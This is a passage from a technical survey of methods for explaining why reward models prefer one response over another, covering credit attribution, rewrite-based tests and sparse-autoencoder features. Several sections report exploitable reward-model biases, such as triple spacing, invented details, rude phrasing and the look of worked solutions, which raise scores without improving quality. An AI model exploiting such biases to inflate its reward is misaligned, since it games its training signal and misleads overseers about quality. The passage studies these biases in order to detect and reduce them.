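The credits add up exactly to the margin r(A) − r(B). A feature with the same value in both responses gets zero credit, and reversing the direction of the comparison flips the sign of every credit.

The formula follows a straight line, but other routes from B to A also give credits that add up to the margin. Cheng illustrates this with the score r = x₁x₂. Let B be (1, 1) and A be (3, 2), so the margin is 6 − 1 = 5:

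| Route from B to A | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change x₁, then x₂ | 2 | 3 |
| Change x₂, then x₁ | 4 | 1 |
| Straight line | 3 | 2 |

Cheng proves when the route makes no difference. Suppose r is smooth enough to have continuous second derivatives and its features can vary independently within some range. The credit for feature f is then the same along every path between every two points exactly when

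∂²r / ∂x_g ∂x_f = 0 for every other feature g.

All the credits are independent of the path exactly when r is a sum of functions of one feature each. The proof compares two paths with the same endpoints. The difference between the credits they give to a feature equals the integral of r's mixed partial derivatives involving that feature over the surface between the paths. In the example, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the routes that change one feature at a time enclose a rectangle with sides of 2 and 1, so the credits to x₁ along those routes differ by 2.

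Cheng calls these derivatives interaction curvature, but the interactions are between features of the same response. The theorem therefore gives the conditions under which interactions within a response make the credits ambiguous. It is not evidence that the model weighs one response's features against the other's. Cheng presents the straight line as one reasonable choice outside the additive case, not as the correct one. The paper contains no experiments.

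Cheng argues against explaining the two scores separately because each explanation needs a baseline, which may have nothing to do with the choice between A and B. For separable models, the real disagreement is about this baseline.

### A fixed baseline or the rival response

Consider a reward model that values length in wrong answers but not in correct ones:

r = 2·correct + long − 1.5·correct·long.

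| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 |

Suppose response A is correct and long, and response B is wrong and long, so the margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. With a wrong, short answer as the baseline for both, A's correctness gets a credit of (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 and its length gets (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. B's length gets 1. Subtracting B's credits from A's gives 1.25 for correctness and −0.75 for length. These differences add up to the margin, but length counts against A even though both responses are long.

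With B as the baseline, only correctness has to change to turn B into A. Correctness gets 0.5 and length gets 0.

An explainer can reach either answer by explaining each response separately. If B is the baseline for both scores, the explanation of B's score is zero for every feature, so subtracting it from the explanation of A's score leaves the explanation of A relative to B. Using B as the baseline therefore changes the reference point but not the kind of explanation required.

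Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, argue for using a specific example as the baseline. They compare this to the way real-estate agents value a house, by taking the price of a similar house that sold recently and adjusting for the differences. In their data on house prices, one standard method assigned −$97,000 to a house's size of 1,360 square feet, and another assigned −$316,000. The owner can't tell from either figure what size the house is being compared with. If the baseline is a particular house, the owner can see the difference in size, and features on which the houses match get no credit.

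Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that whoever asks for an explanation should choose the reference. A student who wants to know why an essay got a B+ should see it compared with essays that got an A−, not with every essay. They also prove that when replacements come from a collection of references, independently of the features kept, each feature's credit is the average of its credits against the individual references. In the reward example, every short reference gives correctness 1.25 and length −0.75, and every long one gives them 0.5 and 0. If half the references are long, correctness gets 0.875 and length gets −0.375, although no single reference gives those credits.

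Averages can also hide large effects. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. On average, the hour of the day got credit for only 3 of the 210 predicted rentals. Yet it had the largest credit, positive or negative, in more than 60% of comparisons with individual references. Similarly, an explanation of a reward model against a pool of typical responses could give length almost no credit on average, even if length decides many individual comparisons.

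But the fixed baseline's credit of −0.75 for length reflects a real effect. The responses' shared length reduces A's advantage, since the margin would be 2 instead of 0.5 if both were short. A developer who used B as the baseline would not see this effect. Which baseline is better depends on whether the developer wants to know what separates these two responses or how the margin would change if both were different.

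An example in *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) seems to favor ignoring shared features. Its model ranks job applicants and multiplies an applicant's score by 0.1 if they don't meet the minimum requirements. When every applicant met them, explanations of individual scores gave the requirements a large credit, although they could not affect the order. The RankingSHAP method hides a feature for all applicants at once and measures how their order changes. It gave the requirements a credit close to zero.

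That result depends on explaining the order instead of the margin. Suppose two applicants would score 2.4 and 2.0 if they met the requirements. The margin is 0.4 when both meet them and 0.04 when neither does. The same applicant wins either way, but the margin is ten times larger when both meet the requirements, so an explanation of the margin should give the requirements some credit.

A fixed baseline also helps when a developer compares many responses. Each response gets one set of credits, so the differences between them are consistent. When credits are computed against the rival response instead, they may not add up across comparisons. In the example, correctness gets 2 when a correct, short answer is compared with a wrong, short one, and 0 when a correct, long answer is compared with a correct, short one. Comparing the correct, long answer directly with the wrong, short one gives correctness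 1.25 instead of the sum, 2. Cheng calls this discrepancy a triangle curl and shows that the discrepancies sum to zero across features, so the margins remain consistent. Because the credits depend on which pairs are compared, anyone who averages them over a dataset should report the pairs used.

### Swapping features one at a time

Using the rival as a baseline can also reveal an interaction that is not visible in either response. Keep the same reward model, but let A be correct and short and B be wrong and long. A scores 2 and B scores 1. Turning B into A one feature at a time produces two hybrids:

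| Response | Correctness from | Length from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: wrong, long | B | B | 1 |
| Hybrid: correct, long | A | B | 1.5 |
| Hybrid: wrong, short | B | A | 0 |
| A: correct, short | A | A | 2 |

The interaction between the two changes is 2 − 1.5 − 0 + 1 = 1.5. Shortening the answer lowers the reward by 1 point if the answer is still wrong and raises it by 0.5 if the answer is already correct. Averaging over the two orders gives correctness 1.25 and the change in length −0.25, which add up to the margin of 1.

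The 1.5 comes from the term −1.5·correct·long, which describes how correctness and length interact within one response. It is positive here because the swap adds correctness and removes length. It may look like a cross-response interaction because the correct, long hybrid combines A's correctness with B's length, but the model scored that hybrid as a single response.

With a wrong, short answer as the fixed baseline, A's correctness gets 2, B's length gets −1, and there is no interaction. Neither response is both correct and long, so the calculation never scores that combination. Making A longer would lower its score by half a point, but a developer who saw only those credits might expect it to raise the score. The contrast with B shows the loss, and the developer can learn it by scoring one hybrid. To claim that the model weighs A's correctness against B's length, however, the developer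 would need to change a feature of A while keeping B as the other response. The margin of a separable model never shows an interaction under that test.

### Why real texts are hard to swap

Swapping features between two houses or two tennis players is simple, because every house has a size and every player has a height. The words in two responses don't correspond in this way. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, response A is "Canberra" and response B is "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Replacing B's first word with A's only word gives "Canberra capital of Australia is Sydney", from which a developer learns little about either answer, and B's other five words have nothing to swap with.

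Matching words by meaning works better here, since exchanging "Sydney" for "Canberra" produces a sensible sentence. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an automatic method that measures the distance between every token of the chosen response and every token of the rejected one, then looks for an overall matching that keeps these distances small. A token can partly match several others, and some tokens can have only weak matches. The method turns these matches into weights for training a language model. The matches would be harder to use for swapping, because when a token is partly matched to three others, it is unclear which word should go into the hybrid.

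Pairwise Integrated Gradients blends the vectors that represent words, which avoids having to choose words. It still needs rules for pairing the vectors and for filling the gap when one response is longer. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four possible fillers for a baseline: zeros, the vector for a masked word, the vector for padding and the average of all word vectors. The choice of filler affects the credits, and using the rival response as the baseline removes this choice only where the two texts overlap.

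The points between the texts may also be unrealistic. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) notes that points on a straight line between two words may be far from any real word. The reward model's gradients at such points describe its behavior on inputs it will never receive. The 2024 method and the earlier one in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) bend the path so that it passes close to real words. This makes each point more realistic, but the words may still not form a plausible sentence.

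Hybrids can be incoherent even when they are grammatical. Suppose A is "The capital is Canberra because the federal parliament sits there" and B is "The capital is Sydney because Sydney is the largest city." Swapping only the named capitals produces two answers that contradict their own reasons. A reward model that penalizes contradictions would give both a low score, and the calculation would then show a large positive interaction between the name and the reason. That interaction reflects the model's response to coherence, which may have nothing to do with why it prefers A to B, since both original answers are coherent.

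*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) shows how much impossible combinations can matter in a simpler setting. The paper explains why a model rejected a 35-year-old's loan application. The data included the applicant's age and a life stage determined by age (young, middle or older). A standard method mixed features from different people, which created 35-year-olds in the "older" stage, and it gave life stage the largest credit, 0.23. Allowing only combinations consistent with the data reduced life stage's credit to exactly zero and made age the top feature.

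In a loan database, a program can find such rules by checking whether each age always goes with the same life stage. There is no comparable list of rules for text, and someone would have to write the hybrids in the table above before a reward model could score them.

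## The view that responses should be rewritten and rescored

A developer can have a language model write realistic variants of a response, making it longer, politer or wrong while leaving the rest unchanged, and then see how the reward model's score changes. Advocates of this approach want explanations to name attributes that people understand, and they accept an attribute as a reason only if changing it changes the score.

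Comparing existing responses with and without an attribute is easier than rewriting them, but it can mislead. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) imagine a dataset in which negative texts also contain more typos. A reward model that penalizes typos but is unaffected by sentiment would score the negative texts lower on average, and a developer might conclude that it penalizes negativity. Rewriting a negative text as a positive one while keeping its typos would leave the score unchanged.

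### Testing whether an edit flips the preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, test 15 attributes chosen in advance, including correctness, harmlessness, clarity, assertiveness and verbosity. They use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as the rewriter:

1. GPT-4o picks out the words in a response that bear on each attribute.
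2. For one attribute at a time, it rewrites the response around those words. It makes the preferred response worse and the other one better.
3. The reward model scores the 15 rewrites of each response.
4. The researchers compare each rewrite with the other original response and record whether the preference flips.

A rewrite that flips the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves the preference unchanged is called a semifactual. For example, a vaguer version of the winning answer is a counterfactual if it loses and a semifactual if it still wins. The share of comparisons that flip when an attribute changes measures the reward model's sensitivity to that attribute.

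The researchers tried this on three small reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. In 69% of comparisons from a harmlessness dataset and 80% from a helpfulness dataset, they found at least one rewrite that made the winning response lose and at least one that made the losing response win. The figure was only 33% for a third dataset, whose responses were much longer. Unguided rewriting by GPT-4o and an older rewriting tool never exceeded 26%, mainly because they rarely improved a losing response enough for it to win.

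One result gives some independent support to the method. Two of the models shared an architecture but had different training data, and only the second was trained on the harmlessness dataset. On that dataset, the second model's preferences flipped most often when a rewrite made the winner more harmful or less careful with sensitive information. In one comparison, both models preferred a response that declined to look up the owner of a phone number, but the rewrites revealed a difference that the original scores alone would not have shown. The first model's preference flipped when the refusal became less polite or less assertive, while the second's flipped only for changes in sensitivity and informativeness.

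The rewrites also revealed that the reward models sometimes prefer rude responses, which the researchers then tested separately. They collected 110 responses like "What do you mean?" and inserted "the hell". The three small models preferred the rude version in 51% to 75% of cases. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters preferred it in 30% and 15%.

Flips are a crude measure, however. An edit that lowers the winner's score by 2 points flips a preference with a margin of 1.5 but not one with a margin of 3, although its effect on the score is the same. The edits may also change more than the named attribute, because GPT-4o is instructed to make the response better or worse than its rival overall as well as on that attribute. A flip attributed to clarity could therefore come from a general loss of quality.

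### Rewriting twice

Even with neutral instructions, a rewriter tends to make changes it wasn't asked to make. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos when they had told it to change only a different attribute. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), accounts for this by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts contain the rewriter's unrequested changes.

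Let Re(y, 1) be response y rewritten to have an attribute and Re(y, 0) be y rewritten to lack it. Leaving out the prompt, the estimated effect of the attribute on the score is

r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute, and

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

RATE averages these differences over a dataset. One of the researchers' test cases shows why the second rewrite matters. They took IMDB movie reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. A misspelled review that began with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the opening "It", the review stayed free of typos and still scored −5.6. RATE's estimate for this review is therefore −5.6 −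 (−5.6) = 0, as expected for a reward model whose scores don't depend on first letters.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two main assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of everything else. The unintended changes then contribute the same expected amount to both texts' scores and cancel out.

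The second assumption rules out an interaction between the attribute and the other changes the rewriter tends to make. Suppose making an answer correct adds 2 points if it contains typos and 3 if it is clean. Since both rewrites are clean, RATE returns 3, even if the original has typos and its score would have risen by only 2.

The second rewrite nevertheless improved the estimates in experiments. In one test, the researchers used FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, and put typos into a larger and larger share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. As they did so, the estimates from raw averages and from single rewrites moved further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero. In another test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be about zero. They made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive,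 until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The raw averages closely followed this correlation. Single rewrites gave estimates near zero that drifted downward, and RATE's barely moved.

On real reward models, raw averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias toward length may come mainly from comparing responses that also differ in other ways. They also found that raw averages overstated how much a reward model designed to correct FsfairX's biases had improved on length, and that this model may have started to penalize complexity.

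RATE's published examples suggest some caution about its estimates for length. A short answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134, GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.040 with a single rewrite and 0.010 with RATE. But the shortened version still explains that these drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices, while the original only lists "smaller form factors". If the second rewrite only partly undoes the first, RATE removes some of the effect of length along with the effect of tidier writing. Across the eight randomly chosen answers published for this dataset, the average estimate is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect, but comparing word counts across the whole dataset would show how much of the drop in the estimate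 comes from incomplete shortening.

RATE also gives separate averages for responses that have the attribute and those that lack it, and these can differ substantially. If an attribute added the same amount to every response's score, the two averages would be equal. A difference can therefore indicate that the attribute interacts with something else in the response or prompt, though it can also arise if the rewriter makes larger changes in one direction than the other.

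An attribute that raises the score isn't necessarily a spurious driver, because people may prefer it too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to create 100 pairs for each of five attributes and had three people judge each pair. The preference models it tested preferred the version with lists or similar structure 89.5% of the time, but the reward models among them differed from the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the structure too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models differed from the majority on more than half of the pairs.

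### Letting a model propose the attributes

Testing a list of 15 attributes can't reveal a preference for an attribute that isn't on the list. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model look at responses with their scores and suggest attributes that might explain the scores. They tested each suggested attribute by rewriting responses, kept the attributes that the reward model favored and a stronger language model disfavored, and had a language model propose variations on those.

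In one run, the search first tried spelling errors, which lowered the score, then repeated words, which lowered it further, and then extra spaces, which raised it. The final version, three spaces between words, raised the score by 0.41 points on average, although the stronger model preferred the triple-spaced text only 3% of the time. The reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, topped a leading benchmark at the time. It also scored answers about made-up events 2.52 points higher when the answers contained invented details.

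Wang and colleagues rewrote responses with models from three companies and looked for effects that held across them. This helps guard against the quirks of one model, but not against habits that all three share, such as tidying up grammar. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee that a rewrite changes only the intended attribute.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, go a step further and train a language model to propose reasons for a particular preference. They call these reasons mechanisms, and each is a short description of something the winning response does, such as "provides a step-by-step explanation". Training has four stages:

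1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes mechanisms for another 4,000 pairs, with four attempts at each.
3. A rewriter adds each mechanism to the losing response and removes it from the winner, and the reward model scores the results. A mechanism passes if the loser's score rises and the winner's falls.
4. For each pair of responses, the explainer learns to favor the mechanisms that passed over an equal number that didn't.

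One of their examples uses the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One response gives v = 24 after several steps, and the other simply states v = 4. The reward model gave the first 4.81 points and the second 2.39. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing the steps from the long one lowered its score by 3.59. The reward model is evidently rewarding the appearance of a worked solution.

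He and colleagues tested the explainers on 300 new pairs, with three mechanisms for each. The table gives the percentage of mechanisms that passed both tests. The last two columns show the most successful explainer for each reward model, before and after it learned from the outcomes of the rewrites.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer before feedback | Explainer after feedback |
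|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

Feedback clearly helped, since before it the explainers did no better than GPT-4o, whose mechanisms they had imitated. The comparison with contrastive explanations is less informative because Jiang and colleagues rewrite responses for all 15 attributes and report what happens, whereas here GPT-4o had to guess in advance which three would matter.

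About half of the best explainer's mechanisms failed on FsfairX. Of all its mechanisms, 16.9% worked only when added to the loser, 10.1% worked only when removed from the winner, and 24.6% worked in neither test. Some of these mechanisms may describe real differences between the responses that the reward model ignores. In other cases, the rewriter may have changed something else that hid the effect, or the attribute may help only one of the responses because of what else they contain. The pass rate can't distinguish between these possibilities. An untested mechanism has roughly even odds of passing both tests, so the explainer is more useful for suggesting what to test than for replacing the tests.

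A pass is also weak evidence, since any change in the right direction counts. If each edit raised or lowered the score at random, a quarter of mechanisms would pass both tests. In another example, the mechanism was asking the user which kind of wave they meant. Removing this question from the winner lowered its score by only 0.31, though the margin between the two responses was 8.78. Adding it to the loser raised the loser's score by 2.47, but the question replaced an irrelevant one about waves on the moon. The mechanism passed, although it accounted for little of the winner's advantage and removing the irrelevant question may have helped the loser.

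Agreement with the reward model's preferences is an even easier standard to meet. Given only the two responses and a mechanism from the best explainer, a language model identified the response that FsfairX preferred 91.6% of the time. Many mechanisms therefore predict the preference without passing the rewriting tests, presumably because winning responses differ from losing ones in many ways.

The same gap affects explanations that researchers judge only by agreement with the reward model. Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write grading rubrics that lead a judge model to the same preferences as a reward model (*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, 2026). For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, the rubrics reached about 76% agreement. One rubric put concrete deliverables ahead of accuracy, which is a useful warning. But the reward model might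 be responding to something that usually accompanies concrete deliverables, and ruling that out would require scoring edited responses.

### Retraining the reward model on its weaknesses

He and colleagues also used the explanations to look for biases. From 50 pairs scored by each reward model, they kept the mechanisms that passed both tests when the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral, this left six patterns, including padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details and adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty. For instance, adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy" makes it more impressive but no more useful.

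To reduce these biases, the researchers had GPT-4o add each one to rejected responses from a preference dataset. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o still judged the chosen response better and found the bias only in the rejected one. They then trained each reward model further on the resulting 528 to 811 pairs, mixed with the same number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

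| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both measure resistance to superficial features. On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted data mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary data accounted for about a third of the improvement for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral. Skywork improved by only about one point on either benchmark. On JudgeBench, which measures general judging ability, targeted training changed the scores by −1.3 to +1.7 points.

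The control shows that the gains didn't come from extra data alone. The explainer may still have been unnecessary, because a developer could have added well-known biases such as padding to the rejected responses without it. A comparison with biases from a preset list would test whether it was needed.

### What one change at a time misses

All of these methods measure the effect of one attribute while holding everything else fixed. The equation example, where the margin was 2.42, shows why these separate effects may not add up to the margin. RewardExplainer proposed three mechanisms: giving steps, restating the equation and simplifying each step before the next. Adding each one separately to the losing response raised its score by a total of 2.83 points. Removing each one separately from the winning response lowered its score by a total of 5.06 points, more than twice the margin. Removing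 the steps probably also removes the simplification within them, so the second total may count the same loss twice. Alternatively, the mechanisms may raise the score more together than they do separately. Finding out how they combine would require a rewrite with two of them removed.

Wang and colleagues did find one kind of interaction by repeating their tests on different prompts. Skywork-V2-8B strongly favored lists when users asked for how-to guides, but showed no such preference across a broad mixture of prompts. The effect of a list therefore depends on the prompt, which a single average would have hidden.

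Interactions across the pair are harder to find by rewriting one response at a time. The judge described earlier uses length only to break ties. A second judge adds the effects of the two changes, +1 for correcting A and −1 for lengthening B. If both answers start out wrong and short, the two judges give the same result for each change alone. They differ only when A is correct and B is long, where the first gives +1 and the second gives 0. Jiang and colleagues never test both changes together, because they always pair a rewritten response with the other original.

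Survey researchers face the same problem in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates with randomly assigned traits. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes these as factorial experiments, meaning that several attributes vary at once. Researchers usually report the average effect of changing one attribute. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that this effect is averaged over the profile's other attributes and over those of the rival profile. If a trait helps a candidate against half of the rivals and hurts equally against the rest, its average effect is zero. Because both profiles vary, researchers can still look for the interaction in the same data.

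### Changing both responses

The simplest such experiment for a reward model has two versions of each response. Let A′ be response A with attribute f changed, and B′ be response B with attribute g changed. The attributes can be different, such as A's correctness and B's length, or the same. The experimenter compares each version of A with each version of B and calculates

I = m(A′, B′) − m(A′, B) − m(A, B′) + m(A, B),

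where m is the margin. For a joint reward model, m would be its preference function.

I must be 0 for a separable reward model, by the same cancellation that removes every cross-response interaction from the margin. This holds even if the rewrites are clumsy. If the rewriter also fixed the typos in A′, that change affects m(A′, B′) and m(A′, B) equally and cancels. The experimenter only has to use the same text of A′ in both comparisons. If the rewriter produces a new A′ after seeing B′, the two texts can differ, and that alone can make I nonzero. Apart from rounding error, a nonzero I for a separable model therefore indicates a mistake in the experiment.

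*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports how a Llama-based reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A short correct one got 4.48 points, a short one with a factual error got 4.47, and a longer one with the same error got 4.66. Suppose a longer correct version would get 4.67.

| Correct response | Incorrect response | Margin | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 0.01 | Correct |
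| Long | Short | 0.20 | Correct |
| Short | Long | −0.18 | Incorrect |
| Long | Long | 0.01 | Correct |

The interaction on the margin scale is 0.01 − 0.20 − (−0.18) + 0.01 = 0, and it would be zero whatever score the longer correct version received. But if the experimenter records only whether the correct response wins, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 1. So preference flips, which Jiang and colleagues use, would show an interaction that isn't in the scores.

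RM-Bench is the closest existing experiment to this design. Its 1,327 prompts each have a correct and an incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. (For the safety prompts, the correct response is the appropriate one, which may be a refusal.) Liu and colleagues report how often a reward model prefers the correct response, but not the margins. One leading model preferred the correct response in only 46.6% of comparisons where the incorrect one had the more elaborate style. Percentages of correct choices can show interactions between the two styles even when a model scores each response separately, as in the example above, so these results can't show whether a model weighs one response's style against the other's.

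With a joint model, the result can be informative, but the rewriter's habits can again affect it. If the rewriter tidies both A′ and B′, an apparent interaction between f and g could come from the tidiness of the two texts. Using RATE's double rewrites for the unchanged versions would make all four texts equally tidy, but the result would then apply to tidy texts. The order of the responses can also affect the model's preference, as it can affect people's choices in conjoint experiments, so the experimenter should run each comparison in both orders.

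Extending the design to all 15 of Jiang and colleagues' attributes would require 16 versions of each response, including the original, and create 225 possible interactions across the pair. A separable model would require only 32 scores, while a joint model would require 256 comparisons, or 512 with both orders.

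## The view that preferences should be traced to internal features

A reward model may respond to a property that nobody would think to test by rewriting responses. Advocates of looking inside the model therefore start with the features it computes and name them afterward.

### Splitting the margin into internal features

Each layer of a language model represents a text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the original activations from the active features. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly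 and label the feature by what those texts have in common.

Suppose that a reward model's score is a weighted sum of such features, r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ(x, y), where zᵢ is a feature's activation and wᵢ is a fixed weight. The margin is then

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = Σ wᵢ [zᵢ(x, A) − zᵢ(x, B)].

Each feature's credit is its weight times the difference in its activation between the two responses. The credits add up to the margin, and no two features interact, either within a response or across the pair. The choice of baseline also doesn't matter, because subtracting the same baseline activation from both responses leaves the difference unchanged. Cheng proved that in this additive case, every path from one response to the other gives the same credits.

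Interactions between words still exist, but they are now hidden in the calculation of each zᵢ. Take the earlier reward model in which correctness and length interact by 1 point. Three internal features can reproduce its scores:

| Feature | Weight | Wrong, short | Wrong, long | Correct, short | Correct, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thorough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
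| Score | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If A and B are both long but only A is correct, the margin of 3 splits into 2 for "correct", 0 for "long" and 1 for "thorough". Someone who edits the text will still find an interaction between correctness and length, because "thorough" is active only when the answer has both. In general, the interaction between two parts of a response is the sum, over all features, of each feature's weight times the interaction in its activation. To find out which words matter together, a developer therefore has to explain the activations themselves, which again requires choosing a baseline.

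A single feature called "good answer", with a weight of 1 and activations of 0, 1, 2 and 4, would reproduce the scores just as exactly but explain almost nothing about them.

Most reward models end in a linear layer, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations just before that layer can split the score into a sum of feature contributions. The sum is nearly exact, missing only what the decoder fails to reconstruct. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the missing part by adding a training penalty for reconstruction errors that change the score. The score can't be split this way if the last step is nonlinear. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, measures how closely a response's activations align with 256 feature directions and passes the results through a small nonlinear network, where features of the same response can interact again.

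### An early study of a preference model

A study posted on an online research forum in July 2024 applied sparse autoencoders to a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J. The researchers trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six layers and examined the 2,000 pairs of responses with the largest margins. They used a gradient-based estimate to pick 300 promising features, then removed each in turn and rescored the responses. They had to rescore because most of the six layers are well before the final score, so removing a feature also changes what later layers compute.

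Removing a feature that responded to the phrase "I don't know" raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. But comparisons between short answers were hard to interpret, because adding punctuation also raised the score. Other features responded to pieces of web addresses, such as "https", slashes and dots. The model scored made-up addresses below an irrelevant fact about Paris, and removing the five most important of these features did not eliminate the difference.

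The model also penalized answers that repeated earlier text. In one example, removing a feature for repeated text closed most of the score gap. The researchers then found a second feature that responded to punctuation after repeated text, and removing both made the scores of three of the four answers about equal. When they averaged over five questions with four phrasings each, the removals affected exact repeats most and unrelated answers not at all. Part of the gap remained even after they removed several more features.

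Having to remove two features to close the score gap does not show that they interact, because their effects could simply add. For example, one could account for 2 points of a 3-point gap and the other for 1. Testing for an interaction would also require the score with only the punctuation feature removed.

### A reward model built from sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the weighted sum part of the reward model itself. They build their model, SARM, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, in two stages:

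1. They train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million passages of web text. They use only the last token of each sentence, in order to capture the meaning of the sentence instead of single words. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
2. They discard the layers above the middle, freeze the encoder and attach a linear layer that turns the features into a score. They then train this layer and the remaining language-model layers on 80,000 comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

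Because the linear layer receives the features directly, reconstruction errors don't affect the margin, which is exactly the sum of the features' contributions. The design did not reduce accuracy. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion. The pretrained features helped, since replacing the trained encoder with a random one reduced the score to 68.4. Training the autoencoder on every token instead of the last in each sentence reduced it to 71.5. But the version with the random encoder also computes its reward as an exact weighted sum of features, although nobody trained those features to mean anything.

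GPT-4o labeled the features from sentences that activated them. Features labeled as calculations and programming or as ethical considerations had positive weights, while those labeled as offensive language or harmful advice had negative weights. Some labels fit their examples loosely. The examples for "ethical considerations" include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." One sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", so it can be credited twice.

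Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety by a constant. This raised the scores of preferred answers to safety prompts and left other scores largely unchanged. Multiplying wᵢ by c changes the margin by (c − 1)wᵢ[zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)], so scores were certain to change wherever the feature was active. The experiment therefore tested where the feature was active, and the result matched its safety label.

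### Features of the difference between responses

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead train the autoencoder on the difference between the two responses. They convert each response into a list of numbers and subtract B's list from A's. They aim to explain annotators' choices, not a reward model. Just 32 features, about four of them active per pair, predicted those choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model. In one dataset, the reasons annotators had written for their choices matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features.

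In this design, a feature can contain a cross-response interaction. Suppose a feature measures how much more formal A is than B, and the encoder sets it to zero unless the difference exceeds 1.5. If the two start out equally formal, making A one point more formal leaves the feature at 0, and so does making B one point less formal. Making both changes raises it to 2, so the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The prediction is still a weighted sum of features, but a single feature can now depend on both responses.

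### Interpreting experts by their contributions

A mixture-of-experts reward model contains several scorers, called experts, and a router that decides from the prompt how much weight each one gets:

r(x, y) = Σ πₖ(x) rₖ(x, y),

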